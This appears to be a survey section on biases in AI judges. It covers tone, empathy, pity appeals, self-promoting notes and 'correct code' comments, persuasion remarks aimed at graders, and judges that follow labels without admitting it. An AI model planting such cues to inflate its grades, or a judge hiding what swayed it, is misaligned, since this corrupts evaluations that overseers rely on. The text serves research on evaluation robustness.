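Emotional tone is the feeling an answer's wording expresses, such as anger or cheer. Sentiment is how favourably a text describes its subject, so a calm report can have a very negative sentiment. Empathy means recognising what the reader feels and responding to it. Tests of "sentiment bias" in judges usually change an answer's emotional tone.

Whether a judge should count emotional tone or empathy depends on the task. If someone writes that their father died last week and asks how to close his bank account, they need the right procedure, but a judge should mark down a reply that lists the forms without acknowledging the death. Tone has no bearing on whether 3.8 is larger than 3.11. If a correct sum comes with an insult, a judge should ignore the insult when checking the sum, but can reasonably count it when deciding which answer is more helpful.

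In the largest tests of emotional tone, judges mostly penalized emotional wording. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* warns of the opposite bias, in which a judge might mistake polite or emotional wording for quality and reward it.

### Four tones on correct answers

For CALM, Ye and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite answers to mathematics and science questions in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, keeping the length and the conclusion. The six judges kept between 65% (Qwen2) and 80% (ChatGPT) of their verdicts when the tone changed, compared with at least 97% when the prompt was identical. Beyond the changes seen on identical prompts, tone changed 19 in 100 verdicts for ChatGPT and 29 to 34 in 100 for the other five. For those five, tone had a larger effect than any other cue in CALM that should not affect the verdict.

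Ye and colleagues concluded that AI judges prefer answers without emotion. Accuracy typically fell when the better answer was emotional and tended to rise when the worse answer was emotional. A cheerful tone had the smallest effect and a fearful tone the largest. They suggested a link to the affect heuristic, people's habit of letting feelings guide their judgements.

The judges of 2026 react at least as strongly. Lukassen and colleagues reused the 150 items for which CALM's released data include emotional rewrites.

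| Judge | Excess (in 100 verdicts) | Accuracy without the tone | Tone on the better answer | Tone on the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 | 87% | 71% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 99% | 38% | 99% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 | 94% | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 | 97% | 42% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 | 98% | 38% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35 | 97% | 27% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35 | 99% | 30% | 99% |
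| Typed decision models (median) | 29 | 99% | 42% | 100% |

The median accuracy of the five 2026 language models fell from 97% to 30% when the better answer had the emotional tone. CALM's result also replicates well. GPT-4o kept 70% of its verdicts in CALM and 69% in the rerun, and GPT-3.5 Turbo kept 80% and 81%.

Measured by excess, tone is the strongest cue for three of the five new language models. For the other two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, an invented citation on the better answer has a slightly higher excess. This comparison understates the effect of tone, because the excess for tone pools rewrites of the better answer with rewrites of the worse answer, which flip almost no verdicts. When only the better answer is emotional, tone affects all five models more than the citation does, though the two tests use different questions.

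A tone on the worse answer changed little because that answer had won only about 3% of comparisons to begin with.

Among rewrites of the better answer, the share of verdicts that changed depends on the type of emotion. The table shows this share for the median judge of each kind.

| Tone on the better answer | 2026 language models | Typed decision models |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 44% | 33% |
| Sad | 75% | 69% |
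| Angry | 80% | 62% |
| Fearful | 76% | 73% |

Cheerfulness has the weakest effect, as it did in CALM. Fear still has the strongest effect on the typed decision models, but anger has the strongest effect on the language models, by a small margin.

A panel of judges would offer little protection. When an emotional rewrite flipped one 2026 language model's verdict, it also flipped another's in 81% of cases, compared with 10% when the first model's verdict did not change. This gap is partly due to the inclusion of rewrites of the worse answer, which leave nearly every judge's verdict unchanged. These rewrites also partly account for the earlier finding that the prompt explains 90% of the variation in flips, because which answer has the emotional tone is part of the prompt.

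### An angry answer about two cars

Both answers in each of these pairs are meant to be correct, and the better one is better only in presentation, which an emotional rewrite changes. An accuracy of 30% therefore does not show that the judges accepted wrong sums because the right ones were rude.

One question asks for the total cost of two cars, a blue one that costs $100 and a red one that is 40% cheaper. The angry version of the better answer begins, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" It then calculates that the red car costs $60 and both cost $160, and includes the phrases "for crying out loud" and "end of story!"

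All the numbers in the rewrite are right, but more than the tone has changed. The rewrite breaks up the calculation with rhetorical questions, gives the total twice, and calls the difference between the two cars a "price slash", which sounds like a discount on one car. A student who needed help with percentages would probably learn more from a plain version, and would enjoy it more. A judge that now prefers the other correct answer may be applying the helpfulness criterion properly.

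Lost clarity may not explain everything. GPT-4-Turbo also wrote the padding, which makes an answer less concise, but padding the better answer lowered the 2026 language models' median accuracy by only 12 points. So a rewrite by GPT-4-Turbo isn't enough to make most judges reject an answer. Rudeness can't be the whole explanation either, since sad and fearful rewrites changed nearly as many verdicts as angry ones.

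The typed decision models answered a separate question for each of CALM's six criteria, such as helpfulness and accuracy, and Lukassen and colleagues averaged the six probabilities. If an emotional rewrite lowered only the helpfulness probability, even from 1 to 0, the average would fall by at most $1/6$, or about 0.17. For six of the eight models, it fell by 0.19 to 0.32. The rewrites must therefore have lowered the probabilities for at least two of the six criteria, none of which is tone or clarity.

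This suggests that a bad impression spreads from one criterion to others. As with claimed majorities, asking separate questions is an unreliable remedy. It cut the average drop from 0.28 to 0.10 for Clef, but only from 0.34 to 0.32 for Jev.

### Why the scores barely moved in another study

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu and colleagues found that tone had almost no effect. They give separate figures for each cue only for Llama 3.1 8B, which gave the original answers an average score of 5.84 out of 10. It gave the "positive" versions 6.01 and the "negative" ones 5.77. On each benchmark, the negative versions scored 0.04 to 0.11 points lower than the originals, too small a drop to be significant.

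The two studies differ in nearly every respect that could matter.

| | Lukassen and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the answer | Cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone | More scholarly wording, or a scornful tone |
| Rival answer | Also correct, but less clear | None |
| What the judge returns | A choice, or a probability for each answer | A score from 1 to 10 |
| Judges with figures for tone | 15, from 2024 to 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B |
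| Main result | Better answer's wins fall from 97% to 30% (median 2026 language model) | Mean score changes by +0.17 or −0.07 |

The positive versions don't conflict with the rerun of CALM, because they aren't emotional. For example, one version describes a man lying on moss as "situated" there and calls moss and trees features "taxonomically associated with a forest biome", which is even more neutral than the original wording. Scores rose by 0.21 to 0.34 points on the four benchmarks about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medical research and graduate-level science, and by at most 0.10 on the other five. These small increases for scholarly wording are consistent with a preference for neutral answers.

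The conflict is about the negative versions. The scornful answer about the moss includes the line "How could this be any clearer?" and describes the forest as miserable, which is close to CALM's angry tone, so a milder rewrite is unlikely to explain the conflict.

A better explanation is that when a judge scores an answer alone, it has no other answer to compare it with. A judge might give a clear answer 5.84 and a less clear but correct answer 5.80. If a scornful tone lowers the clear answer's score to 5.77, the score has hardly changed, but the judge now prefers the other answer. In CALM's pairs, the answers differ mainly in presentation, so a comparison depends almost entirely on it.

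This explanation is less convincing for the typed decision models, which often gave the better answer a high probability before the rewrite. But a judge can give one answer a high probability of being better even when it would score the two almost equally. For example, a person may be certain that one of two correct sums is tidier and still give both full marks.

The judge itself may be another reason. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest judge in the rerun, was also the least affected by tone. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the better-presented answer less often to begin with, so it may be less sensitive to presentation. Size alone can't be the reason, because Kev, a typed decision model with 4 billion parameters, chose the better answer 76 percentage points less often when that answer was emotional.

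Students rated answers that Xu and colleagues had rewritten in different tones, and their average ratings fell between 2.97 and 3.02, where 3 means equally good. These ratings don't settle whether scorn makes an answer worse, because the students didn't rate clarity or courtesy separately and the averages don't separate scornful rewrites from scholarly ones.

An easy way to test how much the format matters would be to have the same judges score CALM's angry answers one at a time and compare the scornful answers from the other study with rival answers that are less clear.

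### Empathy as a criterion

None of these questions comes from a reader who needs comfort. Studies of empathy include such readers, but the judge's task in them is often to score empathy itself, so it should give a warm answer a high score.

In *The Biased Oracle* (2025), a model judge scored how empathetically language models explained medical diagnoses. It gave separate scores, each with a one-sentence reason, for affective empathy (the patient's feelings) and cognitive empathy (the patient's point of view). Cognitive empathy scores stayed at about 2.8 to 3.0 for every diagnosis, while affective empathy scores varied. The researchers suggest that models write more formally and with less emotion for people with technical training.

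Findings like these depend on how the judge scores empathy. If the score is based mainly on phrases such as "I'm so sorry", it will be too low for a plain explanation that tells a frightened patient exactly what they wanted to know. A formal style would then lower the score even if the patient felt just as well understood.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) compares model judges' empathy scores with human rankings. The judges agreed with people almost perfectly when choosing between an empathetic response and a short neutral one. This is an easy test because the two responses differ greatly in length as well as tone, so a judge that scored length instead of empathy would also have done well.

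The same study used GPT and Gemini judges to measure how fine-tuning on warm answers changed models' empathy scores. On everyday questions, most models already scored high, and the training raised their scores moderately. On questions with a reference answer, scores started lower and rose substantially, especially for two models with 8 billion parameters.

Judges reward warmth when empathy is the criterion, even on questions with a checkable answer. If a developer adds the empathy score to a correctness score, a kind but wrong answer can beat a correct one. Suppose each score runs from 1 to 5. A terse answer with the right dose of a drug might get 5 for correctness and 1 for empathy, while a kind answer with a slightly wrong dose gets 3 and 5, so the kind answer wins by 8 points to 6. A developer can prevent this by counting empathy only for correct answers.

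In that example, the judge detects the wrong dose, but the total score hides it. Warmth could also make a judge miss the error, and an empathy score can't reveal whether that happened. The four-version test proposed for detailed answers would show this if warm and plain styles replaced detail and filler.

Under a general instruction, warm wording might count against an answer. CALM's cheerful rewrites are the closest evidence. They made the median 2026 language model switch away from the better answer in more than four of ten comparisons. But a cheerful reply can lack empathy, as it would if the user were grieving. A judge that prefers neutral wording in a maths answer may well prefer warm wording in a message of support. To test this, researchers would have to give judges both kinds of question with the same instruction.

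### Appeals to pity

A writer can also appeal to the judge's sympathy. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) includes pity among seven techniques for persuading a model judge. The writer stresses effort, struggle or a disadvantage, often suggesting that difficult circumstances explain a weaker solution. For example, a student might end an essay by explaining that she wrote it after a night shift. The researchers suspect that models trained on human-like dialogue may respond with "moral leniency".

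A teacher might accept the night shift as a reason to extend a deadline, but it doesn't make the essay's argument any better. If anything, mentioning it is evidence against the essay, because people who are happy with their work have less reason to excuse it, so such appeals are probably more common in weak essays than in strong ones. A judge should ignore the appeal unless it can't assess the essay well on its own, in which case it would be right to lower the grade slightly.

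A test would add the same appeal for sympathy to strong and weak essays, to see whether the judge only becomes more lenient or also overlooks the weak essays' faults. A control version would replace the appeal with a similar sentence about the writer's circumstances that asks for no sympathy, such as one saying she wrote the essay on a train. This would show how much of the change comes from adding any personal remark.

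### Holding clarity fixed

The simplest way to change an answer's tone without changing its clarity is to keep the working the same and add the emotion in a separate sentence. The answer about the cars could read, "The red car costs $60, so both cars cost $160. I can't believe you had to ask." A control version would end with a neutral sentence of the same length. A third version would use the rhetorical questions and repetition of CALM's angry rewrite, but without the emotion. Human raters would first confirm that the angry and control versions are equally clear and that the third is less clear.

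Let $w$ be the share of comparisons that a version wins against the same rival. The effects of tone and of lost clarity are then

$$T = w_{\text{control}} - w_{\text{angry}}, \qquad C = w_{\text{control}} - w_{\text{unclear}}.$$

If $T$ is small and $C$ is large, most of what researchers have called sentiment bias is a reasonable penalty for muddled answers. If $T$ is large, judges penalize emotion even when it leaves the explanation intact. That would be a clear bias in a judge of correctness, but a judge of helpfulness could still reasonably penalize the insult. A penalty for a sad sentence, such as "It makes me sad how much cars cost", would be harder to defend because the sentence insults nobody.

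The test should also include a competing answer that is wrong. If a judge prefers a calm but incorrect answer of $140 to an angry but correct answer of $160, tone has led it to choose the wrong one.

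## Claims an answer makes about its own quality

A self-claim is a statement in an answer about how good the answer is or how able its author is. Examples are a note that someone carefully revised the response, a code comment that the program is correct, and a remark that an expert wrote the answer. Unlike a citation or an endorsement, a self-claim needs no outside source. A policy can add one to any answer in a few words, so it is weak evidence of quality unless someone checks it. Admissions of weakness are somewhat better evidence, because an author gains nothing by warning that a program may fail.

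### A note of careful revision

CALM's test of refined answers is an early version of this idea. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a judge gives an answer a score of 6, a refined version 7, and the same refined version 8 when the original is shown with it. The increase from 7 to 8 comes from the judge knowing that the answer was refined.

Xu and colleagues added a note to the end of each answer, "This response has been carefully revised and professionally refined," without changing the answer itself. The mean score given by the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 5.84 to 6.61 out of 10. The next most effective positive cue, scholarly wording, raised it to 6.01. A note calling the answer raw AI output that no human had reviewed lowered the mean to 5.27, which is 1.34 points below the mean with the first note. The first note was false, while the second was probably true because models had written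 all the answers.

The two notes are about equally long and sit in the same place, so their content must explain most of that gap. Applying the earlier calculation for remarks about reviewers to these notes gives 0.67 points for the content and +0.1 for the mere presence of a note, compared with 0.55 and −1.0 for the remarks. This suggests that a claim of revision is only slightly more persuasive than a claim of approval, but that the judge doesn't mark an answer down just for including a note about revision.

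The note of revision raised scores most on graduate-level science (1.15 points), medical research (1.08) and general knowledge (0.92), and least on school mathematics (0.41). The negative note also had its largest effects on those first three subjects and its smallest on mathematics. A judge would likely show this pattern if it relied on the claim when it couldn't check the answer. The printed prompts leave out the question, and a judge that sees it may react less.

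Putting "GPT-2:" before the answer, as if that model had written it, lowered Llama's mean score from 5.85 to 5.46, while "GPT-4:" left it unchanged.

For the other six judges, Xu and colleagues report only the average effect of five positive cues. It was 0.18 points for Qwen3-14B, 0.15 for Gemma 3 12B, 0.10 for GPT-4o mini, 0.08 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.07 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.02 for GPT-4.1. The note of revision accounts for about two thirds of the five cues' total effect on Llama 3.1 8B. If that share were the same for the other judges, the note would add roughly 0.6 points for Qwen3-14B, 0.3 for GPT-4o mini and less than 0.1 for GPT-4.1. These are rough guesses, but GPT-4.1 very probably reacted less to the note than Llama 3.1 8B did. For it to have reacted as strongly, the other four cues would have had to lower its scores by a combined total of almost 0.7 points.

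Students rated the answers about equally good with and without such notes (2.99 to 3.03, where 3 means no difference), but these averages combine the results for the two notes.

### Comments that vouch for a program

Programs are a good test of claims an answer makes about itself, because a comment can't affect whether the code works. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took 200 programming tasks in each of C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Each task came with one correct and one wrong program written by human contestants. They removed all existing comments, then made six kinds of change that didn't alter what the program does. The judge read the task and the program, reasoned step by step and decided whether the program was correct.

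The table shows, in percentage points, how each change affected the share of programs that three of the judges accepted. The first figure is for correct programs and the second for wrong ones, both averaged over the five languages.

| Change | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment "correct code" (self-declared correctness) | +6 / +11 | +16 / +17 | +27 / +23 |
| Comment that an expert wrote it (authority) | +1 / +2 | −2 / 0 | −2 / −1 |
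| Comment that a beginner wrote it (reverse authority) | −5 / −6 | −12 / −6 | −1 / −1 |
| Comments that misdescribe the program | −24 / −17 | −18 / −6 | −27 / −11 |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | 0 / +5 | +5 / +10 | 0 / +2 |
| One function that the program never uses (illusory complexity) | −4 / −1 | 0 / +2 | −2 / +3 |

The words "correct code" made all six general-purpose judges accept more programs in every language, whether the programs were correct or wrong. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest increases (+33 / +25), while GPT-4o mini (+11 / +8) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (+8 / +10) had increases close to GPT-4o's.

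The expert comments had surprisingly little effect, given that most of them also include a promise of a correct result. One ends with a guarantee of "a correct solution", yet the words "correct code" were far more effective. Perhaps "correct code" looks like a label left by whoever assembled the test, while the expert comment reads as a boast. The judge would then be trusting what it takes for an answer key, which is a different weakness from believing a claim that a program makes about its own quality. Testing a comment such as "I'm sure this works" would help to distinguish these weaknesses.

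As with plausible explanations, the claim mainly makes the judge more willing to accept an answer. On Python programs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 64% of correct and 19% of wrong programs without the comment, and 83% and 35% with it. In signal detection terms, its threshold for accepting a program ($c$) fell from 0.25 to −0.28, while its ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones ($d'$) went from 1.23 to 1.34. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the effect. Across all languages, Claude's accuracy changed by less than half a point, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose by about 4 points because it had been rejecting most correct programs.

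Comments that call the programmer a beginner lowered judges' acceptance of programs in 95% of the cases that Moon and colleagues examined. These comments usually also warn of mistakes. Such a warning might be useful evidence in real code, but the researchers added it to correct and incorrect programs alike.

The comments that misdescribe the program had the largest effect on GPT-4o, although they contain no claim about quality. A false comment is a flaw for anyone maintaining the code, but the judge was instructed to assess only whether the program did its task.

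Adding one unused function to a program had no consistent effect. Adding eight raised the share of correct Python programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted from 80% to 89%, and the share of wrong ones from 37% to 53%. The extra functions made the programs five to six times as long, so length may explain the increase.

Moon and colleagues then had Gemini write test cases before judging. This reduced the effect of "correct code" on wrong Python programs from 12 points to 7 but left the effect on correct ones at 8. Accuracy on unaltered programs also fell, from 72% to 67%. The judge only reasoned about what the tests would show, and running them would have been a stronger check.

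### Remarks addressed to the grader

*Can You Trick the Grader?* tests a wider range of remarks by adding them to wrong solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-4o wrote up to 100 of these solutions for each of six question sets (40 for one set), with errors in arithmetic, logic or notation. Fourteen judges then scored them from 0 to 5 for correctness, clarity, completeness and precision.

Each of the seven techniques had five wordings. The table covers four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen2.5) and six question sets, or 24 cases per technique. The last column gives the average of the percentage changes the researchers report.

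| Technique | What the remark says | Cases in which the score rose | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The grader gave similar solutions high scores before | 22 | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | The author worked hard to be clear and hopes for fairness in return | 23 | +2.2% |
| Identity | A logical model should naturally agree | 20 | +1.8% |
| Authority | A mathematics expert checked the solution | 18 | +1.5% |
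| Flattery | The grader is perceptive enough to see its merit | 16 | +0.4% |
| Majority | 93% of people agree with the solution | 11 | −0.7% |
| Pity | The solution has flaws but took great effort | 7 | −1.0% |

The researchers average only the cases in which the score rose, which gives gains of 0.89% for pity and 3.55% for consistency. This hides the fact that pity and claimed majorities usually lowered scores. GPT-4o, for instance, lowered its scores by 4.5% on average when a majority supposedly agreed with the solution. The strongest technique added only about 0.1 points on the scale of 0 to 5.

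The reciprocity and pity remarks are the closest to claims about an answer's own quality. Both mention effort, but the reciprocity remark describes the work as clear and sound, while the pity remark includes an admission that it isn't perfect. Judges rewarded the reciprocity remark and, on average, penalized the pity remark, much as they penalized the comments about beginners. The reciprocity remark also includes a request for something in return, so its effect may not come from the claim alone.

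Llama 3.1 8B reacted strongly to the note of revision but hardly at all to reciprocity. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reciprocity remark lowered its scores by about 1%, while Xu and colleagues' note raised its scores for answers to questions from the same set by 0.41 points out of 10. In the reciprocity test, the judge saw both the problem and the solution, and every solution contained an error.

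The test included no correct solutions, so it can't show whether the remarks made judges more lenient in general or worse at spotting errors.

### Larger judges, combined remarks and warnings

The size of the score changes suggests that larger judges are safer, although the researchers conclude that they are not, mainly because the scores of some larger models rose in more cases than those of smaller ones. Averaged over all seven techniques and six question sets, the remarks raised scores from the Qwen2.5 models by 2.6% at 1 billion parameters, 3.1% at 7 billion, 1.5% at 14 billion and 1.1% at 72 billion. Llama 3.1 70B's scores rose more often than those of the 8-billion version, but its average change was +0.3%, against −1.2% for the smaller model. GPT-4o's average change was −0.7%.

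Moon and colleagues also concluded that larger models did no better, partly because misleading comments changed the accuracy of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B more than that of their smaller versions. But the smaller Llama accepted only 12 to 28% of correct programs to begin with, so its acceptance rate had little room to fall. With the comment "correct code", the smaller Llama was more easily swayed than the larger one.

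Two remarks together can raise scores by more than the sum of their separate effects. For Qwen2.5 14B, the consistency remark alone raised scores by 2.4% and the identity remark alone by 1.5%, but the two together raised them by 7.8%. This was the most effective of the 21 possible pairs, so a typical pair would probably have a smaller effect.

The same judge compared two solutions to each of 100 problems and originally chose solution A in 36% of cases. With a remark added to A, the judge chose it in 40.5 to 42% of cases for five techniques and in 35.5% when the remark appealed to pity. Most of the gain came from pairs the judge had originally called ties, and B won nearly as often as before. The remarks seem to have broken ties more often than they reversed clear preferences, though 100 problems are too few to be sure about differences of 5 or 6 points.

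A warning that began "Ignore any attempts to persuade you for a higher score" reduced the effect of some techniques, such as consistency, but not of identity or reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make the inflation worse, because the judge included the remarks in its justification. This was a weak test of both remedies because it used only Qwen2.5 14B on one question set, where the original effects were all below 2%, leaving little inflation to remove.

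### What is known about the judges of 2026

No one seems to have directly repeated any of these three experiments on judges released in 2026. Two of the papers appeared that year, but they tested older models.

The reruns of CALM don't fill the gap. Lukassen and colleagues left out all three of CALM's tests of the judge's own text, including the refinement test. Xu and colleagues' version would suit typed decision models better, since the note can be added to anyone's answer and such a model can choose among ten scores. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) tests models that produce text by revising many words at once. However, it covers nine CALM biases in pairwise judging, while CALM's refinement test uses scores.

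The closest result for 2026 concerns claimed authorship. Lukassen and colleagues replaced the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with model names, giving the worse answer a famous name such as GPT-5.6 and the better one a name such as Llama-2-7B. Several typed decision models chose the answer with the famous name. These names were labels outside the answers, so a policy that writes "GPT-5.6:" at the start of its answer might not get the same benefit.

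*Bias in the Loop* (2026) includes related cues in comparisons of two programs. One cue makes the comments around a program more assertive, for example by saying that it "definitely handles edge cases". Another attaches a long note in which the program's author justifies it. Both the cues and the format differ from those in the test of "correct code", so these comparisons don't repeat that test.

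Newer judges may give different results. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) notes that reasoning models judge code better than other models, so effects found with an earlier generation need measuring again. It also describes a test by Mahmud (2026) in which twelve current models reviewed correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. In Moon and colleagues' test, by contrast, GPT-4o accepted 37 to 44% of the wrong programs even without a comment. If newer models are as strict with ordinary programs, a comment that the code is correct may change their verdicts mostly on programs that really are correct.

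## What happens inside the judge and whether it admits the influence

Many judges explain their verdicts, but in experiments they seldom mention the cues they follow. To find out whether a cue swayed a judge, researchers have therefore also examined the numbers inside the model and the probabilities behind its verdicts.

### Labels that judges follow but don't mention

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges pairs of texts, each text with an invented label. Some labels dated the text to 1950 or 2025. Others described the author as educated or uneducated, old or young, male or female, Black or white, or gave the source as a human, an expert, a language model or unknown. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time. Half of the 200 pairs were answers to factual questions from ELI5, a dataset of plain-language explanations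 from Reddit. The other half were short stories from LitBench, a benchmark for creative writing.

Each shift in the table shows how much swapping the labels changed the judge's rate of picking the first text, in percentage points. All the shifts favour the 2025 label or the educated author. The percentage after each shift is the share of explanations that mention the label.

| Judge | Date, stories: shift, mentioned | Education, stories: shift, mentioned | Education, factual answers: mentioned |
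|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16, 0% | 8, 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9, 1% | 19, 3% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71, 0% | 65, 1.5% | 3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14, 0% | 46, 5.5% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31, 0% | 35, 6.5% | 58% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29, 5% | 74, 13% | 76% |

A judge has no reason to mention a label that made no difference, so a low rate of mentioning it is weak evidence of unacknowledged influence unless the shift is large. Claude 3 Haiku's shift of 71 points means that in at least 71 of 100 pairs of stories, it picked whichever story had the 2025 label. Its two verdicts on each of those pairs contradict each other, so the labels must have decided at least one of them. At least 71 of its 200 explanations therefore justify a verdict that the labels decided, but none mentions the date. By the same reasoning, at least 74 of Qwen3-235B's 200 explanations justify a verdict that the education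 label decided, but only 26 of the 200 mention education.

A judge may have a good reason to use a label giving an answer's source or date. For example, an explanation from 1950 may be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right about a factual question. The judge could state that reason, but GPT-4o never mentioned the expert, even though it preferred an expert's answer to one from an unknown source by 18 points.

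Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that open models mention cues more often than closed ones. This holds for Gemma and Qwen on the factual questions, but Llama, also an open model, mentioned them almost as rarely as the closed models did. Mentioning a cue also didn't stop a judge from following it. Gemma and Qwen mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their explanations on those questions and still shifted by 37 and 32 points.

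The response format may partly explain why the judges don't mention the influence. They had to state their choice first and then give "a brief explanation of why this response is better", and the instructions named correctness and clarity as criteria. A short justification written after the verdict is weak evidence of what caused it. Judges that reason before they decide may reveal more. DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought, for example, showed it hesitating to contradict a professor.

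### Mentioning a cue and setting it aside

A judge can also mention a cue that it doesn't follow. On the factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations and Gemma in 25%, but swapping the labels shifted their choices by only 3 and 0 points, respectively. These are net shifts, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The mention rate also counts explanations that dismiss the label, so it doesn't measure how often a judge admits being influenced.

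Claude Sonnet 5.5's reply to the question about Paris is a clear example of a dismissal. Lukassen and colleagues print the full reply, in which the judge first compared the two answers on accuracy and helpfulness, then wrote that the claimed majority didn't change its assessment.

That may well be true of this reply, but it isn't true of the judge in general. Over the whole test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the worse answer 8 percentage points more often when a majority supposedly preferred it. Lukassen and colleagues don't report how often the judges dismissed the claim in writing, but they released all the replies, so anyone could check whether dismissals are rarer where the verdict flipped. A dismissal is some evidence that the judge resisted only if dismissals are rarer in those cases.

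### Explanations that change with the label

Rationalisation means giving a plausible justification that leaves out the real cause. To test for it, Tapwal and colleagues showed judges the same two summaries of a document under different labels and compared both the verdicts and the explanations. In most tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, but the labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older kind of program that copies sentences from the source. The judges saw the pair without labels, with labels, with the labels swapped, and with a badge that looked credible but gave no information. All five judges were small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

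Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanation changed a great deal. Tapwal and colleagues report a change of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two explanations:

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y})}{2}.$$

These values can't be quite right. A $\delta$ of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5, which would make the two explanations nearly opposite in meaning, although they defend the same verdict on the same texts. The figures may be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, a measure the researchers also define.

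Almost any change to a prompt can alter a model's wording, so it matters more whether the explanation starts to echo the label. By the researchers' measure, 43% of Mistral 7B's explanations did so, as did 25 to 35% of Llama 3.1 8B's and at most 10% of the other judges'. The uninformative badge had about the same effect as the labels on the two most susceptible judges. But the measure only records which of two label descriptions an explanation resembles more, so even an explanation that ignored both labels would be matched to one of them. The 43% figure is hard to interpret without the same measure for explanations written with no labels.

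In one test, judges first saw swapped labels and were then shown the supposedly correct ones. With an ordinary prompt, they revised 76 to 85% of their verdicts, even though the summaries hadn't changed. Some of these revisions might have happened without the new labels. The experiment didn't test this, but in Shu's debates, simply asking the judge to look again changed many verdicts.

### Writing down the evidence first

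The remedy that Tapwal and colleagues propose, Proof-Before-Preference, makes the judge collect its evidence before it can favour a summary:

1. The judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, quoting the passages that support them. It gives no scores or verdict yet.
2. It may no longer change the notes, and uses only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
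3. The scores determine the ranking, and the final justification has to refer to the notes.

With this procedure, the judges revised only 5 to 22% of their verdicts after learning the other labels. Much of the improvement may come from ties. Without labels, judges using the procedure called 82 to 94% of the pairs a tie, while judges given the ordinary prompt called almost none a tie. A tie is the right verdict on two equivalent paraphrases, so this result doesn't show how well the procedure protects a verdict when one summary is better.

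The published prompts for Proof-Before-Preference also show the judge the labels while it writes its notes, so a label could slant the notes before the judge locks them. Removing the labels from the prompt would be simpler and safer. The procedure is more useful against cues that are part of the text. When Tapwal and colleagues padded a summary or made it more assertive, 4 to 11% of verdicts shifted towards that summary under an ordinary prompt, compared with at most 2% under Proof-Before-Preference.

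Asking the judge to consider the four criteria without locking any evidence made the bias worse, and 8 to 14% of verdicts changed. The criteria may give a judge an acceptable reason to follow the cue, by counting padding as completeness and an assertive tone as fluency. None of these figures has a confidence interval, and all of them apply only to summaries. The judges tested also rewarded padding, whereas the language models of 2026 penalize it.

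### Finding a bias direction

A judge that returns only a score gives no explanation to check. Xu and colleagues looked inside three such judges, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. This model processes text in 32 layers, and after each layer every token (a word or part of a word) has a hidden state, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. The researchers recorded the hidden state of the last token before the score, because the model computes the score from it.

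A hidden state is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and adding a cue to an answer moves the point. To find out where it moves, the researchers chose answers whose score had changed by at least two points when they added the cue. For each layer $l$, they subtracted the hidden state without the cue from the one with it:

$$\Delta\mathbf{h}_l = \mathbf{h}_l^{\text{cue}} - \mathbf{h}_l^{\text{no cue}}.$$

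Averaging these differences and scaling the result to length 1 gives a bias direction $\mathbf{v}_l$. Another way to estimate the direction is to find the boundary that best separates the hidden states with the cue from those without it, and take the direction perpendicular to that boundary.

The two kinds of estimate gave directions roughly 50 to 57 degrees apart. Random directions in a space with so many dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so the estimates agree much better than chance. Xu and colleagues describe them as converging on a common axis, but they are far from identical. Different cues also move the hidden state in different directions, and the difference becomes clearer in later layers.

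### Pushing the score up and down

A direction could be a mere by-product of the bias. To test whether it affects the score, Xu and colleagues changed the hidden state in one layer while the judge was working:

$$\mathbf{h}'_l = \mathbf{h}_l + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}_l.$$

For a cue that lowers scores, adding the direction ($\alpha > 0$) to an answer without the cue should lower its score too. Subtracting it ($\alpha < 0$) from an answer with the cue should bring the score back up. The researchers used the largest $\alpha$ that kept at least 93% of the outputs valid and changed the ranking of the answers no more than a written cue did.

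The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The second and third columns give roughly the average number of points by which scores moved.

| Cue | Effect of the written cue | Effect of adding the direction | Share of the cue's effect removed by subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about missing sources | 0.78 | 1.62 | 62% |
| Disapproval by reviewers | 1.66 | 3.43 | 61% |
| Note that no human reviewed the answer | 0.59 | 1.13 | 52% |

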